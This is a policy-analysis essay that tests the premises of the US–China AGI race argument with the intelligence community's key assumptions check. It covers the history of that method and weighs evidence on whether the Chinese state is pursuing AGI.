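# The premises of the US–China AGI race argument: a key assumptions check

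## What the race argument claims

The race argument is the belief that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence and that the United States must get there first, together with the premises people offer for that belief. Its many supporters include members of Congress from both parties, Trump administration officials and heads of leading AI companies. They cite it when they argue about how fast to build data centres, which chips American firms may sell to China, and how heavily the government should regulate AI.

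Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and many people in this debate prefer a related term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 100 million expert minds working at once. The differences matter because a system that can do most office work is less valuable than one that can run a weapons programme, and a government may want the first without believing in the second.

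Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Those who expect it soon after AGI usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better still. They call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage hinders all three. In practice, compute means very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

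### The premises and the conclusions

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, observed that people usually debate whether to race without examining the claims behind the argument. He identified four of these claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country can get it soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing remains the best option even after rivals react. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority for one actor to dominate all others.

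In the form that politicians and executives give it, the argument has these premises:

1. China is pursuing AGI.
2. A small lead becomes decisive: being months ahead at the right moment turns into lasting superiority.
3. The winner takes everything, and whoever comes second gets little or nothing.
4. Chip controls, the US export rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them, preserve the American lead.
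5. China will race whatever the United States does.

They draw three conclusions: America should build fast, deny China chips, and avoid rules that slow American firms. Each conclusion leans on different premises.

| Premise | Build fast | Deny China chips | Avoid rules that slow American firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is pursuing AGI | Requires it | Stronger with it, but has other grounds | Requires it |
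| A small lead becomes decisive | Requires it, unless markets lock in the winner | Requires only that a lead is worth having | Requires it, unless markets lock in the winner |
| The winner takes everything | Sets how much risk speed is worth | Raises the stakes | Sets how much safety is worth giving up |
| Chip controls preserve the lead | Does not require it | Requires it | Weaker if it is true |
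| China will race regardless | Requires it | Does not require it | Requires it |

The argument for speed holds only if China is racing to build AGI or about to start. The order of arrival must also matter. If a country that gets there six months later ends up with much the same capabilities, the winner gains little more than a six-month lead. China must also keep going even if the United States slows down, because otherwise mutual restraint would be an easier way to avoid losing.

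The case for denying China chips depends less on the rest of the race argument. It fails if the controls do not work, but it could still hold if China had no AGI programme, because the same chips are also used for surveillance and weapons.

The case against regulation requires the most assumptions. It depends on every premise of the case for speed, and also on the claim that the rules in question would delay American firms by an amount of time comparable to their lead. Its proponents seldom quantify that delay. The premises are also in tension, because the better chip controls work, the weaker the reason for avoiding rules. If the controls can hold China back by a year or two, a safety rule that delays a release by some weeks does not endanger the lead.

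### The case in its holders' own terms

The fullest argument that a small lead would be decisive is *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He argues that once AI can do research, its owner will in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could complete decades of military development in a few years. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological edge that he puts at 20 to 30 years. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He concludes that if superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's.

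Aschenbrenner goes further, finding it plausible that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" would be enough for a decisive advantage, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. He also expects the leader to be able to counter an opponent's nuclear forces, using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He grants that unknown limits and frictions could slow things down, but thinks AI could provide a decisive advantage without godlike abilities.

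In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security holes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a step change and made a shorter version of the same argument. He put the American lead at only three to six months but said that after such a jump "it's very difficult to catch up," according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

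Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has argued that a six-day lead would matter. In his example, whichever side first has a model that finds security holes can spend the six days patching its own or exploiting the other side's (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). That is a real advantage, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But Mast's claim is much smaller than Aschenbrenner's, and evidence for it does little to support the larger one.

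Claims about what the winner gets vary in strength. Bessent told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," in an interview that a blog reposted as *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026). He expected the technology to define people's lives within "a year, maybe 18 months". Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS excerpted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), makes the milder claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." Other countries could still benefit considerably if that claim is true.

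Proponents describe China's aims less consistently. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. As evidence, he cited an April 2025 Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping urged the party to "face up to the gap" and seize the initiative in AI (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra's claim is about leadership in AI, which a government can want without wanting AGI. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. He still advised Americans to assume a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because he expected leaps in American AI to wake up Beijing as well as Washington.

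Anthropic emphasizes chips most. Chhabra testified that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said China invests heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lags only in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which turn up more efficient methods, and that this cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research. An advantage in chips thus becomes an advantage in algorithms and then a durable lead in AI.

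Anthropic illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls, obstructed distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and sped up AI adoption at home and among allies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Chinese firms find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Other countries align with the United States, which gives it a larger market and more influence over global rules.

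In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by deploying them faster in the economy and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through lower-cost markets because they are cheap and good enough, and Chinese military hackers get into more of America's infrastructure.

In that second future, China is close to the United States but not ahead, and Anthropic regards even that as a bad outcome. Its argument therefore does not depend on a small lead being decisive. Anthropic puts the present lead at several months or more, considers that too small, and argues that chip policy can turn it into a large one. Aschenbrenner's version depends much less on chips. He praised the export controls, but he thought China had a good chance of making enough adequate chips within a few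 years and could outbuild the United States in electric power. He thought the American lead lay largely in algorithms, which China could steal from poorly guarded American labs. Someone who rejects the premise about chips can therefore keep most of Aschenbrenner's argument but very little of Anthropic's.

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both make two further arguments. The first is that it matters who wins. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that AI could remove that dependence by automating repression. Aschenbrenner adds that a dictator with perfectly obedient robotic police would no longer need to fear coups or revolts. The second is that America should hurry now so that it can slow down later for safety. Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin and would rush through the most dangerous period of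 development, while with two years it could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by pausing for six months to make sure it can control its systems. Anthropic likewise expects a neck-and-neck race to push labs into releasing models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to require such testing.

The Action Plan, as CNAS reproduces it, contains all three policy conclusions. In it, the White House compares the contest to the space race, sums up its infrastructure policy as "Build, Baby, Build!", promises to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the race framing, collects similar uses of it against regulation. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary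 Pete Hegseth judged moving too slowly riskier than AI whose goals imperfectly match human ones.

Not everyone who accepts the premises accepts that last conclusion. Amodei wants to deny chips to adversaries and keep democracies ahead, but in the same essay he proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, based on American aviation safety rules. President Trump has moved between the positions. According to the article from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, in spring 2026 he postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to hinder the American lead, then less than two weeks later signed one that asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release.

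### Two ideas of winning

Aschenbrenner describes a race with something like a finish line. In his account, whoever reaches superintelligence first, by a large enough margin, gains the power to settle matters, which ends the contest in its current form. Some officials use "race" to mean something different.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). By this he meant the prediction that a leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five major American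 companies competing hard, but added that it could change, as Axios noted in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

If no model pulls far ahead of the rest, winning the race has to mean something else. A month later, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, offered another definition. "The metric is market share," he said at an event that Axios described in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). The aim is for most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications, together called the American "stack". He suggested measuring progress by counting the tokens (fragments of text) that each country's systems process, although nobody has good figures for Chinese use.

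This version drops the premise that a few months' lead in capability becomes decisive. It keeps a weaker form of winner-take-all, in which the gains come from customers and standards. Its conclusion about chips is also different. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that Krishnan defended limited sales of older chips to China, arguing that they protect American firms' market share against rivals such as Huawei while the best chips are still withheld. According to Axios, Amodei had objected that even older chips help China improve its models, which then compete for the same customers. The two versions can agree on regulation, and Krishnan gave the race with China as one reason for not letting California set the rules for AI.

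Amodei has since attacked the market-share view. He traces the wish to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" to habits learned from the internet and telecommunications, and argues that AI "resets the whole game board" at least as much as nuclear weapons did. But his company, Anthropic, does not believe in a finish line either, and warns that the word "race" can give the false impression that one side will at some point conclusively win. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Krishnan's market share roughly corresponds to distribution abroad. Anthropic ranks capability higher, partly because it expects customers to choose the best models.

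The Action Plan partly fits both camps. It makes exporting American AI a central aim and also calls for denying compute to adversaries. This combination helps explain how people who disagree about whether AGI is near can endorse the same race.

### The premise about China's response

None of this counts against both countries slowing down instead. The race argument excludes that option only if China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz notes that advocates of racing commonly assert this and use it to set diplomacy aside. If this is false, an American race for AGI might cause the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

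Aschenbrenner argues that China would race because a small lead in AGI is decisive. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean being left behind for good. Cheating would be too tempting. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms reductions of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain a decisive edge by secretly building more. With AI, he argues, a secret crash programme could overturn the balance. His case against a treaty therefore loses most of its force if a small lead is not decisive.

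Once it is clear that the United States will win, however, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Bessent reasons similarly. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, he said he did not think China would be discussing AI at all if it were ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic also expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large.

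The premise has a strict form and a looser one. In the strict form, nothing America does will change China's course, which rules out an agreement. In the looser form, China will not hold back while it thinks it can win but may bargain once it is clearly behind. This leaves room for a deal, but only after America has pulled well ahead, so it assumes that America's lead can grow. The Beijing talks do not show which form is correct, because the protocol under discussion concerned keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which both governments could want while racing as hard as they can.

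## How a key assumptions check is done

A key assumptions check is a technique from American intelligence analysis in which analysts write down the premises that a judgment depends on and then test each one. It suits the race argument, whose premises people seldom examine. The standard description is in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a guide to twelve techniques for challenging one's own analysis. The online summary *Key Assumptions Check* defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and built an assessment on, often without realising it.

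### Where the technique comes from

Douglas MacEachin ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, recalls in *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA* (1999) that MacEachin spent weekends reading papers the directorate had already published. Among those meant to help policymakers, MacEachin could find no argument behind the judgments in roughly a third and found a flawed argument in another third.

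MacEachin's remedy was "linchpin analysis". Analysts had to name the factors that would decide the outcome ("drivers") and state their assumptions about those factors ("linchpins"). He also wanted them to tell policymakers what changes would make a different outcome more likely. In 1996 and 1997, nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts took a course on this method.

The psychology behind the check came from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who moved from operations to analysis in 1975. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) argues that people can only make sense of events through mental models, and that they tend to fit new information into the model they already have. Collecting more information is therefore unlikely to correct a bad assumption. In the foreword, MacEachin describes forecasts that almost every analyst agreed on and that turned out completely wrong. Often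 the logic was sound but one plausible premise was false.

### The steps

The check has five steps:

1. Write down the judgment where everyone involved can see it.
2. List every premise that must be true for the judgment to hold, including those nobody has stated.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and when it would fail.
4. Keep only the premises that the judgment needs.
5. Name the signs that would show one of them failing.

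The wording of a question can already contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's guide, has a chapter on framing questions, though it does not cover the key assumptions check itself. One of its examples of a badly framed question is "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" "How can America win the race to AGI?" has the same fault, because it assumes that there is a race and that someone can win it.

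Unstated premises are the hardest to find, because the people who hold them don't see them as premises. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, in a textbook excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), advise bringing in outsiders who have no commitment to the prevailing view and having everyone write assumptions on cards before anyone speaks. The group then works through a journalist's questions: Do we know who all the key players are and what they want? Are we assuming that nothing has changed since we last looked?

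In the third step, Heuer and Pherson also ask whether a premise may have been true once but no longer is. This matters for AI because a correct statement about Chinese models or chips can go out of date within months.

The fourth step is necessary because nobody can question everything. In his chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer advises analysts to ask how much their conclusion would change if an assumption changed, and to concentrate on the assumptions that matter most. These are the load-bearing premises, the ones the conclusion fails without. A premise can be load-bearing for one conclusion but not for another. For example, the case for building AGI fast depends on the premise that China is pursuing AGI, but the case for denying China chips does not.

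For the last step, Heuer suggests trying to disprove each assumption and asking how one would know if it had already failed. An analyst who cannot think of anything that would change their mind is probably too entrenched in a mindset to see the evidence. It helps to name the signs of failure in advance, because people can usually explain them away afterwards. For example, someone who believes that chip controls preserve the American lead should say now how small the lead would have to be, and by what date, to prove them wrong.

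### The Washington sniper

The CIA's guide illustrates the check with the sniper attacks of October 2002, in which ten people died around Washington in three weeks. The police and the public came to assume that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The table gives the CIA's assessment of each assumption and what turned out to be true.

| Assumption | The CIA's assessment | Outcome |
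|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely, given past serial killers; little risk in not looking for a woman | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely from past cases, but not certain | False: there were two, John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo |
| He is white | Likely, but less certain; ruling out others would be risky | False: both were Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude people without it | True of Muhammad, an army veteran; false of Malvo, who was 17 |
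| He drives a white van | Possible, from a credible witness, but white vans are common and witnesses described different vehicles | False: they used a dark Chevrolet Caprice |

The focus on a white van did the most damage. After five murders in 16 hours, police had what the teaching case *DC Sniper Case* (2009) calls "one seemingly solid clue", a 20-year-old landscaper's report of a white truck. Once people started looking for white vans, they saw them everywhere. The killers were shooting through a hole in the trunk of their Caprice. According to WTOP's *The futile search for a white van in shootings* (2012), a witness noticed the car at the scene of a killing on the second day, and police received up to a dozen reports about it during the three weeks of shootings.

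A key assumptions check might have stopped investigators from treating a possibility as a fact and giving too little weight to reports that did not fit, though it would not have identified the killers. But the CIA chose this example after the arrests, when it was easy to see which assumptions deserved doubt. It rated both "male" and "acting alone" as highly likely on similar grounds, but only "male" was correct.

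### Three ratings

Heuer and Pherson sort assumptions into those that are basically solid, those that are correct with some caveats, and those that are unsupported or questionable. For the premises of the race argument, the equivalent ratings are:

- **Supported:** good evidence from independent sources backs the premise in the form that the argument needs, and no comparably good evidence points the other way.
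- **Supported with caveats:** the evidence backs a narrower or weaker version, or backs the premise only under conditions that may not last.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence does not back the version that the argument needs. The premise may still be true.

A premise's rating describes the evidence for it, not whether it is "load-bearing", meaning that the conclusion depends on it. An unsupported premise that isn't load-bearing does little harm to the argument. Nobody can observe the future, so evidence for premises about it has to come from similar past cases, trends, and whatever tests people have been able to run on the mechanism that is supposed to bring the outcome about.

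### Telling evidence from repetition

A premise can seem well supported only because many people repeat it. To check for this, the analyst traces the claim to its original source, counts how many sources are independent of one another, and asks what each could have observed.

The Defense Intelligence Agency tells its analysts to judge the source and the information separately, because an excellent source can pass on third- or fourth-hand information. It has them ask what access the source had to the events, and warns of circular reporting, in which one report comes back through another channel and looks like confirmation. It adds that regular checks keep weak judgments from "becoming fact over time".

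The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraqi weapons shows how this happens. It judged that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. American agencies had about a hundred reports on the subject, but nearly all came from one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated them.

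Analysts therefore had close to one independent source. A few other people had given supporting reports, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and nobody had withdrawn his report. Curveball claimed to have worked on the programme and to have witnessed a fatal accident there in 1998, but American analysts could not question him themselves. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that he had not been in Iraq at the time of the accident. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

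A RAND study of analytic tradecraft quotes the commission's conclusion that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". If they had been less sure that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, they would probably have found a single unverified witness less convincing.

Ten researchers who each tested Chinese models are much better evidence about China's progress than ten officials who cite the same estimate, because the officials amount to one source. An American chip executive can see what Chinese customers order but has no special insight into what the Politburo intends. Repetition isn't evidence against a claim, though, since people also repeat things because they are true.

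### The arithmetic of several premises

Suppose a conclusion depends on four premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. At 60% each, it is 13%. Heuer warned that people tend to average such probabilities when they should multiply them, and so put too much trust in long chains of likely events.

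This arithmetic can also give the wrong answer, because premises are often correlated. For example, if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a small lead is more likely to be decisive and the winner is more likely to keep the gains. If four premises each have an 80% chance of being true and are always true or false together, all four are true 80% of the time. If no two are ever false together, all four are true only 20% of the time. The same four estimates therefore allow any answer from 20% to 80%. The sound procedure is to estimate how likely each premise is given that the earlier ones are true.

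Some conclusions also need fewer premises or can be reached in more than one way. The case for building fast requires that China is pursuing AGI and will keep racing regardless, and that either a small lead is decisive or markets lock in the winner. If these four claims are independent and each has a 60% chance of being true, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the last two is true. The whole case then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.84, or 30%, more than double the 13% from multiplying all four probabilities.

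Multiplying probabilities also lets a critic make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. If the critic splits a claim into ten steps and grants each a generous-sounding 80%, the whole claim gets only 11%.

A low probability does not settle what to do. In CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, Davis observed that an analyst who calls something unlikely usually means odds of about three to one against, and is ready to move on. A policymaker may find a one-in-four chance worth pursuing. A 13% chance of permanent domination by a rival would justify a good deal of expense, though the risks of racing should be weighed the same way.

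### Whether it works

The technique spread after the intelligence failure over Iraq. In May 2004 the CIA made all its analysts and their managers attend a half-day session on tradecraft, according to its *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004). A law passed that year required analysts to use structured techniques, as *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* notes. In *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the National Research Council lamented how little the techniques had been tested.

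For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) conducted interviews in 2014 which suggested that no agency yet routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. In a pilot study, they read 63 intelligence papers and found structured techniques in 18.

Only one paper in the sample, from the CIA, relied mainly on a key assumptions check. It set out the evidence for and against four assumptions behind a widely held judgment, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if each assumption was wrong. Artner and colleagues thought this approach worked well for specialists but would frustrate a senior official who wanted a single forecast. Papers that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the others, but the pilot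 did not test whether their forecasts were more accurate.

None of the earlier experiments that Artner and colleagues collected tested the key assumptions check, and their results were mixed. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and did little in another. Some studies of devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view, found that it made people more confident in what they already believed. Later trials have mostly examined analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares several explanations against the same evidence. In a 2018 trial, analysts trained in that method were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method.

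Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more general criticism in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argued that designers of these techniques treat biases as if they ran in one direction, even though a cure for overconfidence can easily produce underconfidence. They also argued that breaking a judgment into many steps can add random error, because people carry out the steps inconsistently. Both problems could affect a key assumptions check. Repeatedly asking how a premise might fail can make a sound premise look weak, and two competent groups may list different assumptions.

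Pherson often says that about one in four assumptions collapses on careful examination. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, an entry in an online library of methods, classes this figure as a practitioner's observation with no traceable study behind it, so it is too weakly supported to repeat as evidence.

The better argument for the technique is that it makes reasoning visible. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, accepts that gains in accuracy may be modest but argues that a structured assessment leaves a record others can review and correct. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want analysts to combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. That seems sensible because, unlike a list of assumptions, a forecast with a probability and a date can be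 scored later.

### Ritual and selective doubt

A check is only a formality when nothing in it could change the conclusion. Artner and colleagues warn against such "box-checking exercises", and their sample appears to include some. Many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. An author can meet the requirement by listing premises that nobody disputes and leaving out the contentious one.

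Selective use of the check is harder to spot because each step may be sound. A critic of the race argument can list its premises, demand proof of each, multiply pessimistic guesses at their probabilities and conclude that the argument fails, yet never test the case for restraint in the same way. That case has its own premises: that China would slow down too, that each side could detect cheating, or that coming second would be tolerable. Supporters of racing can be just as selective, demanding proof that a treaty would work while assuming that a lead would last.

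A key assumptions check should apply the same standard of evidence to a premise and to its denial. If the evidence that China is pursuing AGI is weak, that does not establish that China isn't pursuing it. The denial is a separate claim about the intentions of a secretive government, and it needs evidence from people who were in a position to know.

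## Whether the Chinese government is pursuing AGI

"China is pursuing AGI" combines four separate claims about the Chinese state: that it names AGI as a goal, funds work towards it, organises a central project to build it, and has leaders who expect it soon. Some of these claims can be true without the others. The United States, for example, has funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, for most of that time without a crash programme or any expectation of fusion electricity within a few years.

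The race argument depends mostly on whether Beijing has a central project to build AGI and whether it expects AGI soon. If Beijing treats AGI the way governments have usually treated fusion, as a distant research goal, it is not racing, and an American delay of a few months would matter little. Chinese companies may be racing independently of the government, but that is a separate premise with its own evidence.

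### One term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement stems from translation. 通用人工智能 is the standard Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence", but 通用 also means "general-purpose", so the term can describe any AI that handles many kinds of task, as opposed to one that only recognises faces or plays Go. ChatGPT already qualifies in that sense, so an official who promotes 通用人工智能 may only want better chatbots in more factories.

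Chinese writers use both senses, sometimes in the same outlet. In November 2026 the newspaper Guangming Daily published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?") by Fan (2026), who works at a research centre of the industry ministry. Fan put the English letters "AGI" after the Chinese term and asked whether human society needs such a thing at all. Two weeks later the newspaper's website, 光明网, ran *科技观察｜通用AI席卷千行百业，为何自动驾驶是个例外* (2026), an article about self-driving cars that uses the same term for technology already spreading through the economy, with GPT-style models as the example.

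### What the national plans contain

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English. The plan's headline aim was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The term 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) appears in a list of research topics, in the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

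The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from an American think tank, treats that phrase as the start of a state AGI policy. It also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The second quotation is weak evidence, because generalisation in machine learning means doing well on data not seen in training, which a good spam filter does. The article also contradicts itself, since it later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

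In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant cites an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan had a goal of building AGI. The article prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The denial seems right about the plan as a whole, because one item in a list of research topics is not a national goal, however it is translated.

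The term reached the top of the Party in April 2023, when the Politburo, its body of about two dozen senior leaders, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to its risks. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, and the leaders may well have meant models of that kind.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But none of the phrases it quotes from the plan contains the term "AGI". The targets also count against Jamestown's conclusion, because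 officials can only aim for 70% adoption within about two years if they have in mind products that exist or nearly exist.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Here "AGI" fits better than "general-purpose AI", because China already had general-purpose models in wide use and had little need to look for a path to them. However, 发展路径 ("development paths") can also mean how an existing technology should develop.

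The surrounding words help decide between the two. In 2023 the Beijing city government called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The plan uses nearly the same phrase alongside nearly the same technologies. According to American Affairs, Chinese advocates of embodied AI tend to think that scaling up language models will not lead to AGI, but that robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world might. A planner who shared that view would put embodied intelligence and AGI side by side, as the plan does.

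So the Chinese state probably does name AGI as something to work towards, though with little emphasis. "Explore" is among the weaker verbs in Chinese planning, and AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the online post. A participant in the discussion replies that five-year plans steer money and the careers of provincial leaders, so even a short phrase can matter. If so, more detailed policies should follow, and their wording will settle much of the dispute.

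### What the state pays for

The clearest case of state funding is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). It opened in 2020 with support from the Beijing city government and the ministries of science and education, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Jamestown, BIGAI's task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people. That is AGI in the strong sense, so there is no translation problem here.

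BIGAI's approach to AGI differs from that of American labs. Zhu has compared data-hungry AI to a parrot, which repeats what it hears, and wants machines more like a crow, which works out how to solve a problem from little experience. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that explores simulated rooms and gives itself tasks. Zhu's speech of July 2026, published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), has "independence of thought" in its title. If Zhu is right about the science, counting China's chips would miss part of its AGI effort. Otherwise, BIGAI is still a respectable research institute, but it won't build AGI first.

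Wuhan is another example. A 2025 study by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes how the city is putting embodied AI into industry, commerce and public administration. The systems are meant to learn from real-world data as they work, which is supposed to lead to AGI while also serving the state's ideology and its supervision of society. CSET's evidence is valuable because it comes from Chinese-language material about actual institutions and projects. But it is not fully independent of the evidence about BIGAI, because one of the Wuhan institutes has links to Zhu. It also does not establish whether Wuhan's officials are funding this work to reach AGI, or to get smarter factories and closer surveillance while the researchers hope for AGI.

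Jamestown lists many other local schemes. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for "general AI" and held a 2023 competition with over 300 teams. Winners could get provincial subsidies if they set up in Anhui. Inner Mongolia held a similar competition for over 120 enterprises. Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025 covering embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.

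Some of this is AGI research, and some is ordinary industrial policy labeled as AGI. The Anhui and Inner Mongolia events were competitions in the *application* of general AI, which implies that the term referred to technology that already exists. Even the Beijing measures of 2023, among the most explicit, mostly promise computing power, data, support for large models, and uses in medicine, finance and driving. Local governments compete for companies, and using a term from a national speech helps them justify subsidies.

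The sums are also modest next to American spending. China's national AI investment fund, set up in 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and AGI is not its stated purpose. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. This compares a government fund with private companies, and China's own companies spend far more than the fund. But the gap shows that the Chinese state would barely be competing if it relied on its own money.

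### The missing central project

A central AGI project would put chips, researchers and money under one authority with a schedule. China has run a central project before, to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. That programme, known as "two bombs, one satellite", is still the country's model of national mobilisation. In March 2023 Zhu, as a member of China's top political advisory body, proposed giving AGI the same status. The proposal would have been unnecessary if the state were already doing this, and nothing public since then suggests that the leadership agreed.

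Jamestown instead describes a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, sets standards and funds research while companies turn the results into products. China has run other strategic industries in much the same way. The effort is serious, but it is far from the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that a congressional commission urged Washington to start in 2024. China's AI chips are scattered among competing companies, telecom operators and local data centres, many in eight regional hubs. A government that wanted one very large training run as soon as possible would have strong reason to bring them together.

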